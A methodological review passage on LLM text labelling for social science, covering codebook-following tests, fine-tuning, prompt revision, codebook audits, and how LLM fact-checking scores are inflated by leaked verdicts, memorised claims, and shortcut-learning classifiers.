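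Mishra and colleagues repeated the swapped-label test on Halterman and Keith's datasets and counted how often each answer matched the moved definition and how often it matched the original label. They ran Mistral-7B on 1,000 texts per dataset with ten different rearrangements, and Llama-3.3-70B on 200 texts with one:

| | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Protests, Mistral-7B | 10.8% | 55.8% |
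| Protests, Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Political violence, Mistral-7B | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Political violence, Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Manifestos, Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 30.3% |
| Manifestos, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 49.5% |

In the remaining cases the model chose another category or gave no valid label. The larger model followed the moved definitions more often on protests and political violence, but it still kept the original label about twice as often as it followed them. On manifestos it never followed the moved definitions.

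The swapped-label test is arguably unfair. A human coder who read that "aid" means a threat of violence might suspect a misprint, and He and colleagues did not give people the same codebook for comparison. Researchers instead change the boundary of a familiar category, for example by deciding that strikes don't count as protests. A model might manage that even if it can't handle swapped labels. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover new category boundaries.

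The generic-label test is fairer, because nothing in the prompt contradicts the definitions. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, ran it with Llama-3.3-70B on political violence. Hiding all twelve category names lowered macro F1 only from 0.720 to 0.689, so the model could work mainly from the definitions. F1 for "Other" fell from 0.404 to 0.235 without its name, but F1 for "Riot" rose from 0.667 to 0.804. The codebook defines a riot more narrowly than everyday usage does, normally leaving out clashes with the police, so the name may have misled the model. A researcher whose definition departs from ordinary usage could test whether replacing the name with a neutral code improves the labels.

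These tests show that small models from 2023 and 2024 relied heavily on the names, and that a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024 still did so when a name and a definition conflicted. None of the studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which are much more capable and probably follow unusual instructions better, though how much better is unknown. Researchers can run the tests at little expense on whatever model they plan to use.

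### Fine-tuning and labelled examples

When prompting isn't good enough, a researcher with labelled texts can fine-tune a model on them. Halterman and Keith trained Mistral-7B on 20,978 labelled reports of political violence, each with the full codebook in the prompt, and weighted F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82. On protests it rose only from 0.65 to 0.72, where always choosing the most common category would have scored 0.51. On manifestos it rose from 0.15 to 0.38 after almost 18 hours of training, which is too low for most purposes and well below the 0.7 that Halterman and Keith had hoped to exceed.

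Fine-tuning may not make a model better at following the codebook's definitions. Mishra and colleagues ran the swapped-label test on two small models before and after fine-tuning them on each of the three datasets. In all six cases the fine-tuned model kept the original label more often, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The share of answers that followed the moved definition rose clearly in only one case, by 2 points. Training had made the models better at reproducing the coders' past decisions, which is useful for labelling more texts in the same way. If the definition later changes, the researcher will probably have to relabel the training texts as well, because changing the prompt alone may have little effect.

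Fine-tuning can also make a classifier worse on one category even when its average score is good. Tai and Li compared Halterman and Keith's fine-tuned Mistral-7B with zero-shot Llama-3.3-70B on the same 573 reports. The fine-tuned model had a higher weighted F1 (0.784 against 0.714) but a lower F1 for "Other" (0.232 against 0.404). It found only 16% of the reports in that category.

Another way to use labelled texts is to put a few in the prompt. For each new text, a program retrieves the most similar labelled texts and adds them with their labels. With 20 retrieved examples, Mishra and colleagues raised Llama-3.3-70B's weighted F1 on political violence from 0.704 to 0.806 without any training. With eight, its F1 on manifestos rose from 0.485 to 0.570.

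Most of the gain from the examples came from their labels. Mishra and colleagues also tried a simple vote, which gives each text the most common label among its retrieved examples without using an LLM. On political violence and manifestos, the vote achieved 74% to 93% of the gain that Mistral-7B got from the examples. In another test, they swapped the names "assassination" and "terrorism" in the codebook but kept the old labels on the examples. Llama-3.3-70B's F1 under the new codebook was 0.392, compared with 0.793 when they relabelled the examples to match. A researcher who revises a codebook but keeps the old examples in the prompt may therefore get labels that follow the old rules.

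Retrieval also works better when the collection contains texts from the same source. When Mishra and colleagues removed from the collection all examples drawn from the manifesto that the model was labelling, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 fell from 0.570 to 0.524. The score for a party being coded for the first time will probably be closer to the lower figure.

### Rewriting the prompt

Researchers without labelled texts can only rewrite the prompt. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured how many of a model's mistakes this corrects. They tested nine models, from Mistral-7B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, on five datasets of toxic or hateful comments. Each model first labelled comments with only the task's name in the prompt, then again with the dataset's official definition, with four labelled examples, with both, or with a prompt that an optimisation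 program had improved.

Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the original mistakes. They corrected 51.8% of the mistakes that models had made with a stated confidence between 60% and 70%, but only 20.8% of those made with confidence above 90%. Larger models were not easier to correct. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, had the highest correction rate at 44.2%, and Qwen-2.5-72B had the lowest at 27.8%.

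A prompt that corrects some mistakes can also introduce new ones. Mistral-Small's accuracy was about 78% before it was given a definition of hate speech from a Twitter dataset. With the definition, it corrected 73.7% of its mistakes but got 21.0% of its previously correct labels wrong. On 1,000 comments at those rates, it would correct about 162 of its 220 mistakes and make about 164 new ones, so its accuracy would not improve. Such new mistakes are one reason giving models the official definition raised their average accuracy by less than two points, from 80.3% to 82.0%.

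Casanova and colleagues then gave the models definitions that belonged to other datasets, and the models adjusted to them. With a definition of hate speech that required an attack on someone's race, religion or similar identity, the share of comments they flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With a broad definition of toxic behaviour in online games, it was 13 points too high. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% under every definition. It was 88.1% with the correct definition and highest, at 90.6%, with a wrong one. High confidence therefore shows at most that a model is sure of its answer under the definition it was given, not that the definition is the right one.

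This seems to conflict with the swapped-label tests, where models mostly ignored the definitions. The difference may be that a narrow definition of hate speech still describes hate speech. Models seem to follow a definition that changes the boundaries of a familiar concept, but not one that contradicts the concept's name. If so, a definition of protest that excludes strikes is more likely to work than the swapped-label results suggest, though no experiment here tested that directly.

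Casanova and colleagues also report that accuracy varied by 17 points with the choice of definition but by only 5 points, on average, with the choice of model. This comparison overstates how much the choice of definition matters in practice, because most of the definitions they tried were deliberately wrong, and no careful researcher would choose from such a range. Still, it shows that an unsuitable definition can make even a good model much less accurate.

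These were mostly judgements about toxicity, so the numbers should not be applied to political labels. In a smaller check on irony and subjectivity, labelled examples corrected more of the mistakes, 45.0%. The general pattern probably applies to misinformation, because "misinformation", like "toxic", is an everyday word with several competing definitions, and the classifier usually makes a yes-or-no decision. A prompt with a broad definition will flag more posts than one with a narrow definition, and the model's confidence does not show which definition the researcher should have used.

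Better prompts may correct even fewer mistakes on misinformation than on toxicity, unless they also supply evidence. Many errors about political claims come from missing facts, and a model cannot learn from a better definition whether Thom Tillis was still a senator on a given day. Labelling party manifestos also differs from detecting toxicity because the model must choose among dozens of technical categories. Casanova and colleagues warn that models may fail in other ways on tasks with many categories.

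One of their methods should also be useful for political concepts. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then used a program to measure how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Among models labelling the same dataset, those whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41 over 54 model-dataset pairs). A researcher could ask several models what makes a political claim misleading and compare the answers with her codebook before she labels anything. The correlation is moderate, so the comparison can help her choose between models but cannot replace a test on labelled texts.

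### Auditing a codebook

When a model's label disagrees with the reference label, the model may be wrong, the codebook may be unclear, or the reference label may be wrong. Halterman and Keith read samples of Mistral-7B's answers and judged that the reference label was wrong in 4% of cases for political violence, 8% for manifestos and 10% for protests. Tai and Li developed a procedure for finding which of the three is the cause and for repairing the codebook if needed. In their main example, Llama-3.3-70B labels texts using the political violence codebook.

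They first split the labelled reports into a development set of 573, which they use to find problems, and a held-out sample of 1,045 for the final test. The model labels the development set, and they calculate precision, recall and F1 for every category. They then focus on any category whose F1 is clearly lower than the rest and on the category with the largest gap between precision and recall. "Other" had the lowest F1, at 0.404. "Government attack on civilians" had the largest gap, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46.

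The model put only 42% of the true "Other" reports in the right category. It labelled 30% of them "Assassination" and 12% "Terrorism". It also put some riots, assassinations and terrorist attacks in "Other".

Then, for each kind of mistake, a person reads five to ten of the affected reports with their codebook entries and reference labels, and decides what caused it. If the codebook clearly supports the reference label, the model made the mistake. If it clearly supports the model's label, or if very similar reports have different reference labels, the reference labels are the problem. If the entry is vague or contradictory and could be clarified without changing the concept, the codebook is the problem. If a disagreement can be settled only by inventing a new rule, it goes to the experts who defined the concept.

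For "Other", Tai and Li blamed the codebook. The entry covered events that were hard to categorise and gave coders few positive reasons to choose the label. The entry for "Assassination" was also too broad. An assassination is the deliberate killing of a chosen target, but a clarification extended the label to cases where "a body is found with bullet wounds" or signs of torture. Many reports from Pakistan describe such bodies and give no clue about who killed the person or why. A model that followed the clarification would label these reports "Assassination", but the original coders had often chosen "Other".

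They changed only these two entries:

| | Original entry | Revised entry |
|---|---|---|
| Other | Events that are hard to categorise, such as injuries from unexploded ordnance, or where the source of the violence is unclear | Only when the report gives too little information about attacker and target, or the event belongs to no other category; never as a default |
| Assassination | Includes any body found with marks of violence | Includes such a body only if the report shows that the killer singled out the victim; otherwise "Other" |

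They made the changes one at a time and tested each version on the held-out reports. The table gives F1:

| | Original codebook | "Other" revised | Both revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.779 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| All 12 categories (macro F1) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.734 |

F1 for "Other" rose by about 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.19). "Riot" improved although its entry was unchanged, because the model stopped putting some riots in "Other". The gain for "Assassination" was too small to tell apart from chance. Macro F1 hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that the revision did nothing. The improvement would matter a lot in a study that counts assassinations and very little in one that counts drone strikes.

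For "government attack on civilians", the problem was inconsistent reference labels. Tai and Li found near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' hideouts, some labelled "attack on civilians" and others "attack on non-state combatants". The model labelled all six of their examples as attacks on combatants. Rewriting the codebook to match inconsistent labels would have made no sense, so they left the entry unchanged and reported the problem. Recall for the category on the held-out reports fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

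The procedure takes relatively little reading. When Tai and Li repeated the first steps with only 20 reports per category, "Other" was the weakest category in 96% of 200 random draws. But the procedure requires reference labels and uses them as the standard for success. A higher F1 on the held-out reports shows that the model reproduces the old coders' decisions better, but not that the new wording defines assassination better. Tai and Li say a stronger test would have people apply the old and the new codebook independently.

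### Rules that coders know but did not write down

Tai and Li also audited a codebook by Tom Hunter that classifies what national leaders say after European Union summits. A leader may claim credit for an outcome, share the credit, shift the blame, or describe what happened. Hunter's coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision. Other researchers gave the published codebook to independent coders, who reached only about 0.43, far below the usual minimum of 0.667. Hunter's coders had probably settled many borderline cases in discussion without writing the answers down. Like the independent coders, an LLM has only the text of the codebook.

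The audit found a gap in the codebook. Coders were supposed to treat statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, but under another rule leaders could claim credit for future actions. If a prime minister says that Europe must adopt the plan her government drew up, both rules apply and give different labels. Tai and Li added a sentence to make "must" and "should" statements descriptive only if they give nobody credit. On held-out statements, Llama-3.3-70B's macro F1 rose from 0.651 to 0.679.

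The same sentence did not help a second model, Gemma-4-31B, whose macro F1 stayed at about 0.65. Gemma's main mistake was to treat credit that a leader shared with the EU as credit for the leader alone. Tai and Li's clarification of this point raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044, but lowered Llama's by 0.029 and Llama's macro F1 by 0.035. The revisions to the political violence codebook transferred better to Gemma. Together, they raised its F1 from 0.456 to 0.509 for "Other" and from 0.760 to 0.840 for "Riot". A team that switches to a new model should therefore test its codebook again, including any clarifications it wrote for the old one.

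Often there is no published codebook to test. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes an attempt to redo the labelling in a set of political science studies, most of which had not published the codebooks their coders used. The researchers had GPT-5.5 reconstruct each missing codebook from the article, then checked every part against the article. This method can recover only what the original studies published, so any unpublished rules that the coders agreed among themselves are still missing.

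## Misinformation labels compared with fact-checkers' verdicts

To label misinformation, a model needs a clear definition and information about whether the claim is true. Researchers usually test a model's labels on claims that professional fact-checkers have already rated. They show the model each claim without the rating, ask it to rate the claim and count how often the two ratings match. The test takes little work because fact-checkers publish their verdicts. But a model can match a verdict without checking the claim if the fact-check was in its training data or if it finds the fact-check online while answering.

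### Two grades or six

PolitiFact tested ChatGPT on 40 claims in the spring of 2023. Abels (2023) reported in *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* that ChatGPT gave the same rating as the site on half of them. It also gave inconsistent answers, and its knowledge was out of date.

Larger tests from that period show better results, but only when the ratings are coarse. *Leveraging ChatGPT for Efficient Fact-Checking* (Hoes, Altay and Bermeo, 2023) found that ChatGPT was right about 69% of the time when judging PolitiFact claims as simply true or false. On the full six-point scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for claims rated True to 47% for claims rated Mostly True, according to a summary by DeVerna and colleagues.

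The 69% should be compared with a baseline, the score a program could get without checking any claims. Of the 6,137 claims that DeVerna and colleagues scored in their own test, 60% were rated Mostly False or worse, so a program that always answered "false" would be right 60% of the time, or 75% if Half True also counted as false. Hoes and her co-authors used a different sample, so their baseline may differ, but a score near 70% on a choice between true and false may be only a little better than no checking.

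Agreement falls when six grades replace two, partly because random guessing gets half the answers right with two options and a sixth with six. The middle grades also depend on judgement. In the wording DeVerna and colleagues gave their models, a Mostly True statement is accurate but needs clarification, a Half True one leaves out important details, and a Mostly False one contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts. As with the minister's unemployment figures, people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a missing detail was "important" or "critical". Scores also fall because accuracy and F1 count a neighbouring grade as completely wrong.

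Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each claim with its author and date, first alone and then with access to Google. With access, the model wrote its own queries, read ten results at a time and could search up to three times. The researchers removed every result from a fact-checking site in their data so that the model could not look up the verdict. Search improved accuracy, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but both struggled with ambiguous verdicts. Even with search, accuracy on PolitiFact's six grades ranged from 0% to 86%, depending on the grade and the set-up.

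### What fifteen models knew and what search added

DeVerna and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests. They took 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all of them from 2024 and early 2025, and gave each one the claim, the name of whoever made it and the definitions of the six grades. Some were standard models, some were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and some could search the web. The researchers then repeated the test with summaries of PolitiFact articles added to the prompt. The table gives macro F1 for nine of the models on the same 6,137 claims:

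| | Own knowledge | With web search | With six summaries, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 |
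| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |

The standard models, using only their own knowledge, had macro F1 scores between about 0.1 and 0.3. GPT-4o's accuracy was 27%, lower than the 31% that a program always answering False would have got. That program's macro F1 would have been only 0.08, because it would never find the other five grades. Part of the accuracy gap is due to the models also being able to answer "not enough information", which never matches a PolitiFact grade.

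Reasoning raised macro F1 by about 0.06 on average. The best reasoning model, o1, gained 0.12 over GPT-4o, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did slightly worse than the ordinary Flash. This makes sense if the models mostly lacked facts, because reasoning longer about whether a senator voted for a bill in 2011 helps little when the model has no record of the vote.

Search greatly raised the scores of the two OpenAI models and slightly lowered those of the two Google models. The links in the answers explain much of this difference. GPT-4o with search gave at least one link in 64% of its answers, and in 46% it linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave links in 14 of its 6,137 answers and Flash Thinking in none, so they probably made little use of search. DeVerna and colleagues, unlike Quelle and Bovet, did not block fact-checking sites. That is realistic,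 because a person who asks a chatbot about an old claim also benefits from old fact-checks, but it means that the jump from 0.26 to 0.76 comes partly from finding PolitiFact's verdict.

### When the summaries contain the verdict

The last column of the table shows the results with summaries, which raised macro F1 by 233% on average across the models. GPT-4o with both search and summaries reached 0.92, the highest score in the study. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that leading models can assign the right label when they have good information.

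The researchers had GPT-3.5 condense each PolitiFact article into a paragraph, then added the site's rating to the end as "PolitiFact verdict" followed by the grade. They stored 24,451 of these summaries in a database. For each test claim, a program retrieved the three, six or nine most similar summaries and put them in the prompt. The database included summaries of the articles about the test claims themselves. The matching summary was among the top six for 98% of claims and usually came first, so the prompt usually contained PolitiFact's own verdict on the claim being tested.

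So in nearly every case the prompt contained an article about the exact claim, with the correct answer at the end. The model had to notice which of the six summaries was about this claim and repeat its grade. Even this matching was hard for Llama 3.2 3B, which scored only 0.38. The high scores are good evidence that models can connect a claim with an existing judgement, but little evidence that they could have reached the judgement from the facts.

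The researchers did not test the second ability, which would have required removing the rating from the summaries or the matching article from the database. Removing the rating alone would not have been enough, because they had told GPT-3.5 the verdict and asked it to focus on the article's main conclusion. A summary ending "experts said there is no evidence for this" would still reveal the verdict. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) describes earlier datasets with the same problem, in which the evidence for a claim often came from the fact-checking article that had judged it, so a model could copy the verdict.

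Even with the answer in the prompt, the models made errors, and these were concentrated among claims rated Pants on Fire. GPT-4o with search and summaries correctly labeled 98% of the claims rated False but only 64% of those rated Pants on Fire, and it probably labeled most of the rest False. For Pants on Fire claims, retrieval also failed more often and the models answered "not enough information" more often.

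Matching is still useful because politicians repeat themselves and a false story can circulate for years after somebody has checked it. A program that recognises an old claim in new words saves fact-checkers time, but it helps to measure its contribution separately. Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) built a system called ClaimCheck that first looks for a related fact-check from a trusted organisation. For new claims, it writes questions about the claim, searches the web for answers and reaches a verdict from them. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checkers had rated, ClaimCheck got 62.6% of verdicts right, and matching improved its results by only 2.8%.

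When nobody has checked a claim yet, the database contains no matching article, and the model has only its own knowledge and whatever is on the web that day. The first two columns of the table are therefore a better guide to performance on unchecked claims than the third. The second column still overstates that performance, because the models' searches could find the published verdict. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that most of their claims were made well before the test and that the models may perform worse on emerging claims.

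### Claims the model has already read about

Even when the prompt leaves out the fact-check, an LLM may have learned the verdict in training. The training data of a model trained on web text up to 2024 probably covers the major claims of 2020, and often how they turned out. If the model labels such a claim correctly, it may be reproducing the outcome from its training data, which it could not do for a claim made after that data was collected.

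Lu and Setiawan tried to measure this by hiding names. They asked Qwen3-14B, an open model, whether each of 2,554 AVeriTeC claims was true or false, without giving it any evidence. Then they replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders and asked again:

| | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| True claims labelled true | 42.1% | 13.1% |
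| False claims labelled false | 84.6% | 93.7% |

Accuracy barely changed, because 68% of the claims were false and the model got more of those right by answering "false" more often. It lost most of its ability to recognise true claims. For example, it answered "true" with complete confidence to the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19, and "false" with equal confidence once the researchers had masked the claim.

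One masked claim read that a place had developed a vaccine to fight a person, because the masking program had mistaken COVID-19 for somebody's name. Nobody could verify that, so some of the drop in Qwen3-14B's results after names were hidden must come from lost information rather than from the model's memory of its training text. To separate the two causes, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before almost all of the claims. Hiding names made GPT-2-XL label more true claims "true", whereas it had made Qwen3-14B label fewer. They concluded that memory explains most of the drop in Qwen3-14B.

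The control is weaker than it looks because GPT-2-XL was right on 61% of the claims, which is worse than always answering "false", so it may not have been judging them meaningfully. Hiding the name also removes both background knowledge, such as the fact that Russia runs a vaccine programme, and memory of how a particular claim turned out, which are different things. Still, the experiment shows convincingly that the model relied on names rather than on anything in the wording, and that overall accuracy can hide this.

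The evidence a researcher gives a model can also include web pages published after the claim, such as pages from June 2020 about a claim from March. Lu and Setiawan worked out publication dates for the pages supplied with AVeriTeC. Qwen3-14B was right on 75.3% of claims with no evidence, 78.2% with only the pages they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% with all the pages. Much of the gain from 78.2% to 84.4% arose because more than half the claims had no page with a usable early date, so the model had no evidence for them until it was given all the pages. Among claims that did have early evidence, the later pages added 3.1 points. In a second dataset, where few of the pages were newer than the claims, they added nothing. This seems to be a modest problem whose size depends on how the researchers collected the evidence.

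### Tests on claims from late 2025

One way to reduce the effect of memorized answers is to test models on claims made after their training data ends. In 2023, Quelle and Bovet looked for a sudden drop in accuracy at that cutoff and found none. They thought this might be because OpenAI kept updating its models with human feedback. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found another explanation, that many new claims are about facts from before the cutoff.

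The researchers collected 901 claims in English that recognised fact-checking organisations had published in the last three months of 2025. One was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model could refute it by combining his birth year, 2006, with the constitutional minimum age for senators, 30. Another was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks to avoid disturbing a sleeping walrus. This was broadly true, and the BBC had reported it in 2022.

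To find such cases, the researchers asked each model to write a fact-check of the claim from memory. A program extracted the evidence from this article and from the human fact-checkers' article, and measured how similar the two sets were. If three measures of similarity all passed a threshold, the claim counted as familiar to that model. By this standard, 17% of the claims were familiar to GPT-5.2 and 29% to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, with the other four models in between.

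He, Cheng and colleagues then had each model check all the claims with web search and choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". The table gives macro F1 on the claims that were familiar to the model, on the rest, and on a strict set of 154 claims that no measure had flagged for any of the six models:

| | Familiar claims | Other claims | Strict set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.577 | 0.528 | 0.517 |
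| GPT-4o mini | 0.564 | 0.468 | 0.391 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.611 | 0.525 | 0.509 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.612 | 0.499 | 0.488 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.548 | 0.526 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.575 | 0.472 | 0.470 |

Every model did up to 11 points worse on unfamiliar claims than on familiar ones, but the drops for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 3.0 Flash ranked first on familiar claims and GPT-5.2 on unfamiliar ones.

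The order in the last column deserves little weight, because the strict set contains only 19 supported claims and a few of them could move a model several places. Fact-checkers had refuted 68% of the claims in this set, so answering "refuted" every time would have been right more often than the most accurate model, which reached 64%. That strategy would have a macro F1 of only about 0.27, so the models were doing something useful. But a platform could not tell from macro F1 alone how often the models' labels would be right.

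Whether familiar claims should count as contaminated depends on the purpose of the test. A human fact-checker who knows the minimum age for senators would legitimately use that knowledge too. A test of how well a system labels the claims that actually circulate should include familiar ones, since many circulating claims are about settled facts. He, Cheng and colleagues wanted to measure how well systems handle news, and for that purpose familiar claims make a system look better than it is.

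OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may well do better on claims that need new evidence. The newer models were also trained on more of the web, including the published fact-checks of the claims from 2025, so the same 901 claims would be a poorer test for them.

### English, Russian and Ukrainian

Almost all of these tests use claims in English, the most common language in the models' training data. Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested other languages in *In generative AI we trust*. They wrote 25 statements on COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, the Holocaust, climate change and LGBTQ+ issues. Each topic had three false statements, one true one and one borderline one, which contained some truth but was misleading. They wrote each statement in three languages, with no source or with one of four sources, such as "US officials" or "Russian social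 media users", which made 375 prompts. They entered each prompt by hand into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4.

| | English | Russian | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, correct | 79% | 70% | 68% |
| Bing Chat, correct | 66% | 70% | 66% |
| Bing Chat, no answer | almost none | 14% | 10% |

ChatGPT was clearly better in English. Bing Chat's scores look the same in all three languages, but it often declined to answer in Russian and Ukrainian. If it was right on 70% of the Russian prompts and declined 14%, it was right on about 81% of those it answered, compared with 66% in English. It may have declined the harder prompts. Combining refusals and wrong answers into one score would hide this. The distinction matters when the labels are counted, because refusals leave gaps in the data, while wrong answers distort it.

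The gap was much wider when the researchers asked whether a statement was a conspiracy theory. ChatGPT was right in 81% to 86% of cases in every language. Bing Chat was right in 76% of cases in English, 36% in Russian and 26% in Ukrainian, mostly because it did not answer the question.

The test had only 25 different statements, and the five versions of each differed only in the source, so a few statements that ChatGPT misjudged in Ukrainian could account for its whole drop. Both chatbots are also long out of date. But Quelle and Bovet saw a similar pattern with more claims, and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better on claims in other languages after translation into English. A researcher comparing misinformation between countries should therefore check accuracy in each language and try translating the texts first.

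### How far fact-checkers agree with each other

All these scores are based on the assumption that the fact-checker's verdict is correct. If fact-checkers grade the same claim differently, some of the apparent model error is really disagreement between them, and no model could match them all.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column. Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. Their verdicts on those statements had a Cohen's kappa (a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.52, lower than social scientists usually accept from coders. The two fact-checkers agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the Half True to Mostly False range.

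Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared PolitiFact's verdicts on 749 claims with those of Snopes, a site that began by investigating rumours. After allowing for minor differences between the rating systems, they found only one pair of conflicting verdicts.

The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because Lee and colleagues did not count small differences in grade as conflicts and Lim did. The claims also differed, since Snopes checks many viral rumours, which tend to be plainly false, while Lim studied politicians' statements, which are more often partly true. Fact-checkers seem to agree on whether a claim is broadly true or false but disagree on how severely to rate a misleading one.

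This gives researchers a reason to prefer two or three broad grades when they test a classifier, although it is still hard to decide where to put Half True. A model that reproduces PolitiFact's six grades as closely as the one that scored 0.90 in DeVerna and colleagues' test has almost certainly copied them, since another professional fact-checker working from the facts would probably not agree with PolitiFact so often.

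Critics also question how fact-checkers choose their claims. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers select statements without a systematic method and then treat ambiguous statements as if the facts could settle them. Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that different fact-checkers who examine the same claim usually reach the same verdict, and Uscinski answered that the practice was still naive. Amazeen's argument is a good defence of the individual ratings, but it doesn't show that the choice of claims was neutral, because two newsrooms could apply the same standards to an equally skewed selection.

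If one party's politicians receive more False ratings, the ratings alone cannot show whether those politicians make more false statements or journalists choose to check more of their doubtful ones. PolitiFact prefers newsworthy statements, which favours surprising or outrageous ones over dull, accurate ones.

A skewed selection of claims can distort comparisons of a classifier's accuracy between parties, even if every fact-checker's verdict is right. Suppose a model correctly labels 85% of false claims and 42% of true ones, as Qwen3-14B roughly did in Lu and Setiawan's test. If 80% of the checked claims from one party are false and 50% of those from another are, the model will be right on about 76% of the first party's claims and 63% of the second's. It would look less reliable on the second party although it treated both in the same way. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false claims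 removes this effect and should be the first step in any comparison between parties.

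## Misinformation classifiers on new material and on live platforms

A classifier can learn a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the labels in its training data but has nothing to do with what the labels mean. If every true article in a collection comes from one news agency, a program can score almost perfectly by recognising the agency's style. Testing it on articles held back from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too. The shortcut fails when the program is run on articles from other publishers or on false stories written in the agency's style.

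### A near-perfect classifier and a hundred edited stories

Xiao and Mayer found a shortcut of this kind when they reran a neural network that Nasir and colleagues published in 2021 to separate real news from fake. Its main dataset held 45,000 articles, half of them true, and every true one came from Reuters. The network's accuracy was 0.995 on this dataset but 0.521 on a second one, 804 articles about the war in Syria, which is slightly worse than always answering "true".

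Xiao and Mayer then collected 100 new articles from Reuters and 100 from the *New York Times*, all published in May 2023. Accuracy on these was 0.727 and 0.673. Next they made half of each set false by swapping names, negating verbs and changing statistics, while keeping the outlet's style and tone. Accuracy fell to 0.507 for Reuters and 0.492 for the *Times*, no better than guessing. The error rates they report imply that the network labelled this share of the articles "true":

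| | Unaltered articles | Altered articles |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 71% | 74% |
| Reuters | 0% | 2% |

The false statements did not affect the labels, but the outlet affected them greatly. The Reuters row is puzzling because the network had been trained on Reuters articles as examples of true news and had just labelled most of the unaltered Reuters set correctly. Xiao and Mayer attribute the difference between the outlets to house style.

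Each cell of the table is based on about 50 articles, and edited true stories are a harder test than most classifiers will face. A program that uses only the text could hardly have passed it, because the wording alone does not show whether a statement is true, as with the claim about Thom Tillis.

### What 248 papers tested

To find out how common such problems are, Xiao and Mayer started from 23 highly cited surveys of the field and searched Google Scholar for the most cited papers on detecting false claims, articles, accounts, networks and websites. They also added papers with high citation rates per year, so that older work would not crowd out newer work. This left 219 papers, and a separate search of four leading computer-security conferences added 29. The papers date from 2009 to 2024. One reader coded all of them, and two coders who independently labelled a random 30 agreed closely.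 Xiao and Mayer also recorded details of the datasets, models and features in 87 papers. The sample favours well-known work and mostly leaves LLMs aside, so the findings describe the classifiers that came before them.

About 70% of the papers that reported scores gave an accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Xiao and Mayer doubted that these scores would be as high elsewhere, partly because of what the classifiers detect. Every paper on articles used a proxy for falsehood, such as angry language or a sensational headline. About 60% of the papers on claims also relied on something other than the claim's content, such as the author's reputation or the replies to a post. Detectors of "troll" accounts were often circular, because they defined a troll as an account that behaves like known trolls.

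The datasets made it likely that classifiers would learn shortcuts. Of the papers on articles, 44% used public collections that were already years old. The others built their own by paying people to write false stories, editing true ones, or combining reputable outlets with satire sites. All of these methods give the true and the false articles different authors and therefore different styles. In one collection of websites, all the real news sites were still online but only 34% of the misinformation sites were, so a classifier could have learned to recognise abandoned sites.

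The tests then failed to expose the shortcuts. In 42% of the papers on classifying articles, researchers trained and tested a classifier on the same topic, such as the 2016 US election or the Boston Marathon bombing. Of all 248 papers, fewer than 10% tested on current data and fewer than 5% in real time. The two website studies that tested in real time both reported large drops in performance, probably because the training data was nearly all news, while most websites carry none.

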